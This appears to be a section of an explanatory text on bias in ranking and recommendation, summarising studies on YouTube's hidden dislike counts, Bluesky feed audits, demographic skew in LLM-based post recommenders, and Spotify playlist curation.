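Freimane (2024), in *Gender Bias, Feedback, and Productivity*, studied a bias on YouTube that came from viewers reacting to one another. YouTube hid its public dislike counts on 10 November 2021, but researchers could still collect them for another 34 days. Freimane compared dislikes before and after the change on videos that had reached the trending list in the US or Canada.

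Before the change, women's videos drew 43% more dislikes than men's, though much of that gap reflected differences in the videos. Freimane trained a model on men's videos to predict dislikes from likes, views, comments, category and timing, then used it to predict how many dislikes each woman's video would have drawn if a man had made it. The gap was about 14% after controlling for this prediction and other factors.

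This controls for quality less well than using identical items. The model's inputs don't include the video itself, and viewers' bias may already have affected the likes, views and comments it uses. The model explained 96% of the variation in dislikes in a test set, but the regression that includes its predictions explains only 57%. The model probably fits a few hugely disliked videos much better than typical ones, so the 14% may partly reflect differences in content.

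The gap was concentrated among the most disliked videos. At the median, women's and men's videos drew about the same number of dislikes, but at the 90th percentile, women's drew about 35% more. This pattern fits YouTube's stated reason for hiding the public dislike count, "dislike attacks", in which people pile onto a video regardless of its quality. The public count let attackers see that others were joining in.

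After YouTube hid the dislike count, dislikes on women's videos fell by about a fifth relative to those on men's, and by about a third at the 90th percentile. Dislikes on men's videos barely changed once Freimane controlled for views and content. Freimane concludes that the gap between women and men disappeared. The estimated gap for the 34 days after the change is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the earlier one. The relative fall in dislikes on women's videos is better evidence that hiding the count helped.

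| Outcome for women relative to men | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded per month | +8.4% | +1% to +18% |
| Views per month | +15.5% | +0.4% to +31% |

Both increases lasted for at least a year. The extra views may have come partly from the extra videos and partly from viewers who no longer saw a discouraging dislike count before pressing play. The intervals are wide, and the estimates assume that nothing else changed women's output relative to men's at the same time. Freimane also checked Japan and Korea, where hiding the count had no detectable effect on the gap in dislikes, and found that women's output and views did not rise there either. A worldwide shift in women's output is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a shift specific to North America could still explain the increases.

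The result matters for population feedback because a public count records past responses and influences new ones. If viewers in a staged trial can see the count, a few hostile responses may attract more, and the platform will treat them as a measure of the video's quality. Hiding the count removes this influence, but the platform can still use the total in its rankings. Freimane reports that dislikes were not used to choose videos for the trending list.

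Other evidence on dislikes and gender is mixed. Garcia (2017) analysed more than 150,000 YouTube videos and found that those with a face in their images tended to get fewer dislikes if a man had posted them, but not if a woman had. Women's videos with faces did get more views and likes. In an experiment by Chen and Han, summarised on the sociology site The Society Pages, the prospect of deletion deterred women from posting but the prospect of dislikes did not. This need not contradict Freimane, because facing a possible dislike is different from receiving thousands on videos that provide a creator's income. Freimane's channels were already successful, with a median of several million views a month, so the study provides little evidence of how a first-time uploader would react.

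### The same text from different authors

Bluesky, a social network, lets anyone publish a feed algorithm for other users to subscribe to. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) audited these feeds with a method similar to the résumé method, but without planting any posts. From February to April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. They then looked for sets of posts with identical text, published by different authors within two hours of each other, and compared their positions in the same feed at the same moment. They found 64,853 such sets in 250 feeds. Most of the texts were headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

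In 33% of the sets, one copy appeared in the top 50 while another did not. In 6.8%, one copy reached the top ten while another was missing. On average, the better-placed copy in a pair received 66% of the pair's exposure, weighted by position, compared with 50% for an even split.

The gap was associated with the author's history on the feed. Wang and Singhal scored a post in position *r* as 1/*r*, so tenth place counts as 0.1, and an absent post as 0. New authors, whose posts the feed had not shown before as far back as the logs went, scored 0.061 lower for the same text, which would move a post from tenth place to about 26th. When a new author competed with one the feed had shown before, the new author's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. New authors who had more followers than their competitor still lost 74% of comparisons. The difference shrank to 0.049 when Wang and Singhal adjusted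 for which copy was posted first, and it remained when they left out any single feed. None of 304 measures of images, links and post type explained the differences.

Being new cannot account for most of the inequality, though, because only 6,768 of the sets, about a tenth, matched a new author with a previously shown one. Among authors with some history, those with more earlier exposure also did better, but the evidence for this was weaker once Wang and Singhal corrected for the number of tests they ran.

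An association with history also doesn't prove that the feeds learn from it. The feeds' code was not available for most of the sample, and a feed that admits only accounts its owner has approved would produce the same pattern without using anyone's responses. Established authors may also collect likes sooner, which would raise their posts in a popularity ranking. Posts with identical text aren't quite equal in quality either, since a reader may reasonably prefer a headline from a known news outlet to a copy from a stranger. Even so, the audit offers rare direct evidence about newcomers, and the penalty resembles the effect of the inherited record in the worked calculation, where other people's older videos determined who would see the bowl video.

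### Posts chosen by language models

A platform could avoid the inherited record by judging a new post on its text alone. Large language models make this easier because they can read a post and follow written instructions about what to recommend, and X has begun to build its own model, Grok, into its recommender. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a system would treat groups of authors equally.

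The researchers used 10,000 posts from Twitter (now X) by 1,000 people who had given details such as their race and age in a survey, so there was no need to guess. Three models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now superseded) each picked ten posts from groups of 100. The researchers varied the instruction, for example by asking for popular, informative or controversial posts. They also varied the information the models received, starting with text alone, then adding like and repost counts, then the author's follower numbers, and finally the author's demographic details.

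Given only the text of posts, the models were more likely to recommend longer posts, more negative posts and, above all, posts about news and social issues. This affected which authors they recommended. Older people posted more about news, and the share of posts by authors aged 65 or over was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among those the models did not recommend. The share by Black authors was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model.

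Adding engagement counts mostly widened the gaps. The table gives each group's share of recommended posts minus its share of the rest, in percentage points.

| Authors | Text alone | Text, counts and demographic details |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| Centrist | −5.0 | −9.1 |
| Right-leaning | +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Democrats | about 0 | +5.3 |
| Republicans | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| High-school education only | −3.2 | −5.7 |
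| Highest income group | +3.7 | +6.8 |
| Black | −2.1 | −2.4 |

Most of the change came from the counts, since adding demographic details afterwards made little difference. Some results don't fit a general claim that engagement data amplifies inequality. Right-leaning authors lost part of their advantage, Republicans went from over-represented to under-represented, and the gap for Black authors hardly moved. Authors aged 65 or over also lost some of the advantage they had with text alone.

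Like counts are population feedback, and they affected the recommendations even though the counts were small and at least half of the posts had no likes. The posts the models recommended averaged 2.8 likes when the models had only the text and 7.8 when they also had the counts. The average follower count of the accounts that posted them rose from about 57,000 to 116,000. In the text-only condition, accounts whose posts were not recommended averaged 6,300 followers. The effect of the counts also depended on the instruction. When the researchers asked for engaging posts, the account and engagement figures produced 58% of the total demographic skew and the text produced 29%. When they asked for controversial posts, the account and engagement figures produced 15% and the text 72%.

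The study measures unequal selection well but does not hold quality constant. Adjusting for topic, length, tone and other features shrank the typical demographic gap by about a third, and a third of the gaps that had been statistically significant no longer were. After adjustment, Black authors remained under-represented in only one of the three models. Whether a topic should count as quality is a matter of judgement. If news posts are more useful to readers, a preference for them is not obviously unfair, even if it favours older authors. The test also had no personalisation, so every reader would have received the same ten posts. A deployed, personalised system could send the posts the models passed over to readers who wanted them.

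### Songs ranked by people

Human editors can also favour groups, so lists ordered by people rather than an algorithm are a useful comparison. Spotify's staff compile the New Music Friday playlists, which rank new songs for each country. Each song keeps its place for seven days, so listeners' responses cannot move it during that week. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) examined 5,736 songs that reached the top 20 of these lists in 26 countries during 2017. Critics had suspected that Spotify favoured the major record labels, which owned part of the company, and neglected women.

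Aguiar and colleagues compared how songs in the same position performed afterwards, rather than trying to measure each song's quality. If curators put two songs in 12th place, they presumably expect both to do about equally well. If songs by women in that position then draw fewer streams than songs by men, the curators have ranked women's songs more generously than their streams justify.

The results contradicted the critics. Songs from independent labels drew fewer streams than major-label songs in the same position, a difference equivalent to a boost of about two places for the independent songs. The equivalent boost for songs by women was 1.4 places and appeared mainly outside the top ten. Aguiar and colleagues calculate that curators ranked songs as if a stream of an independent song were worth 1.40 to 1.45 streams of a major-label song, and a stream of a woman's song 1.08 to 1.17 streams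 of a man's.

Aguiar and colleagues also tried the more common method, controlling for observable differences such as the artist's past streams and the song's tempo and key. Women still appeared to get a boost, but the result for independent labels reversed, and their songs ranked about one place lower than comparable major-label songs. They trust the first method more, since the controls may omit qualities that curators can hear. But major labels may promote their songs more heavily, which would raise later streams for reasons unrelated to the songs. The results held when the researchers used only first-week streams and controlled for placement on other Spotify playlists, but they could not measure all promotion elsewhere.

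The first method also takes listeners' tastes as given. If listeners are prejudiced against women's songs, a curator who ranked only by musical quality would appear to favour women, because women's songs would draw fewer streams than equally good songs by men. A recommender that aimed only at streams would appear unbiased while reproducing the prejudice. What Aguiar and colleagues call bias could therefore be either a partial correction for listeners' prejudice or a preference for weaker songs, and streaming data alone can't show which.

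Human curation also involves feedback. Curators gave better places to artists with more streams in the previous year, so having no record could still count against a newcomer. The difference is that curators appear to have put extra weight on some groups. In the earlier example, a weight of 1.4 on responses to pottery would put the bowl video, at 8%, ahead of the comedy sketch, at 10%. A weight of 1.1, closer to the one curators gave women's songs, would narrow the gap but leave the sketch ahead.
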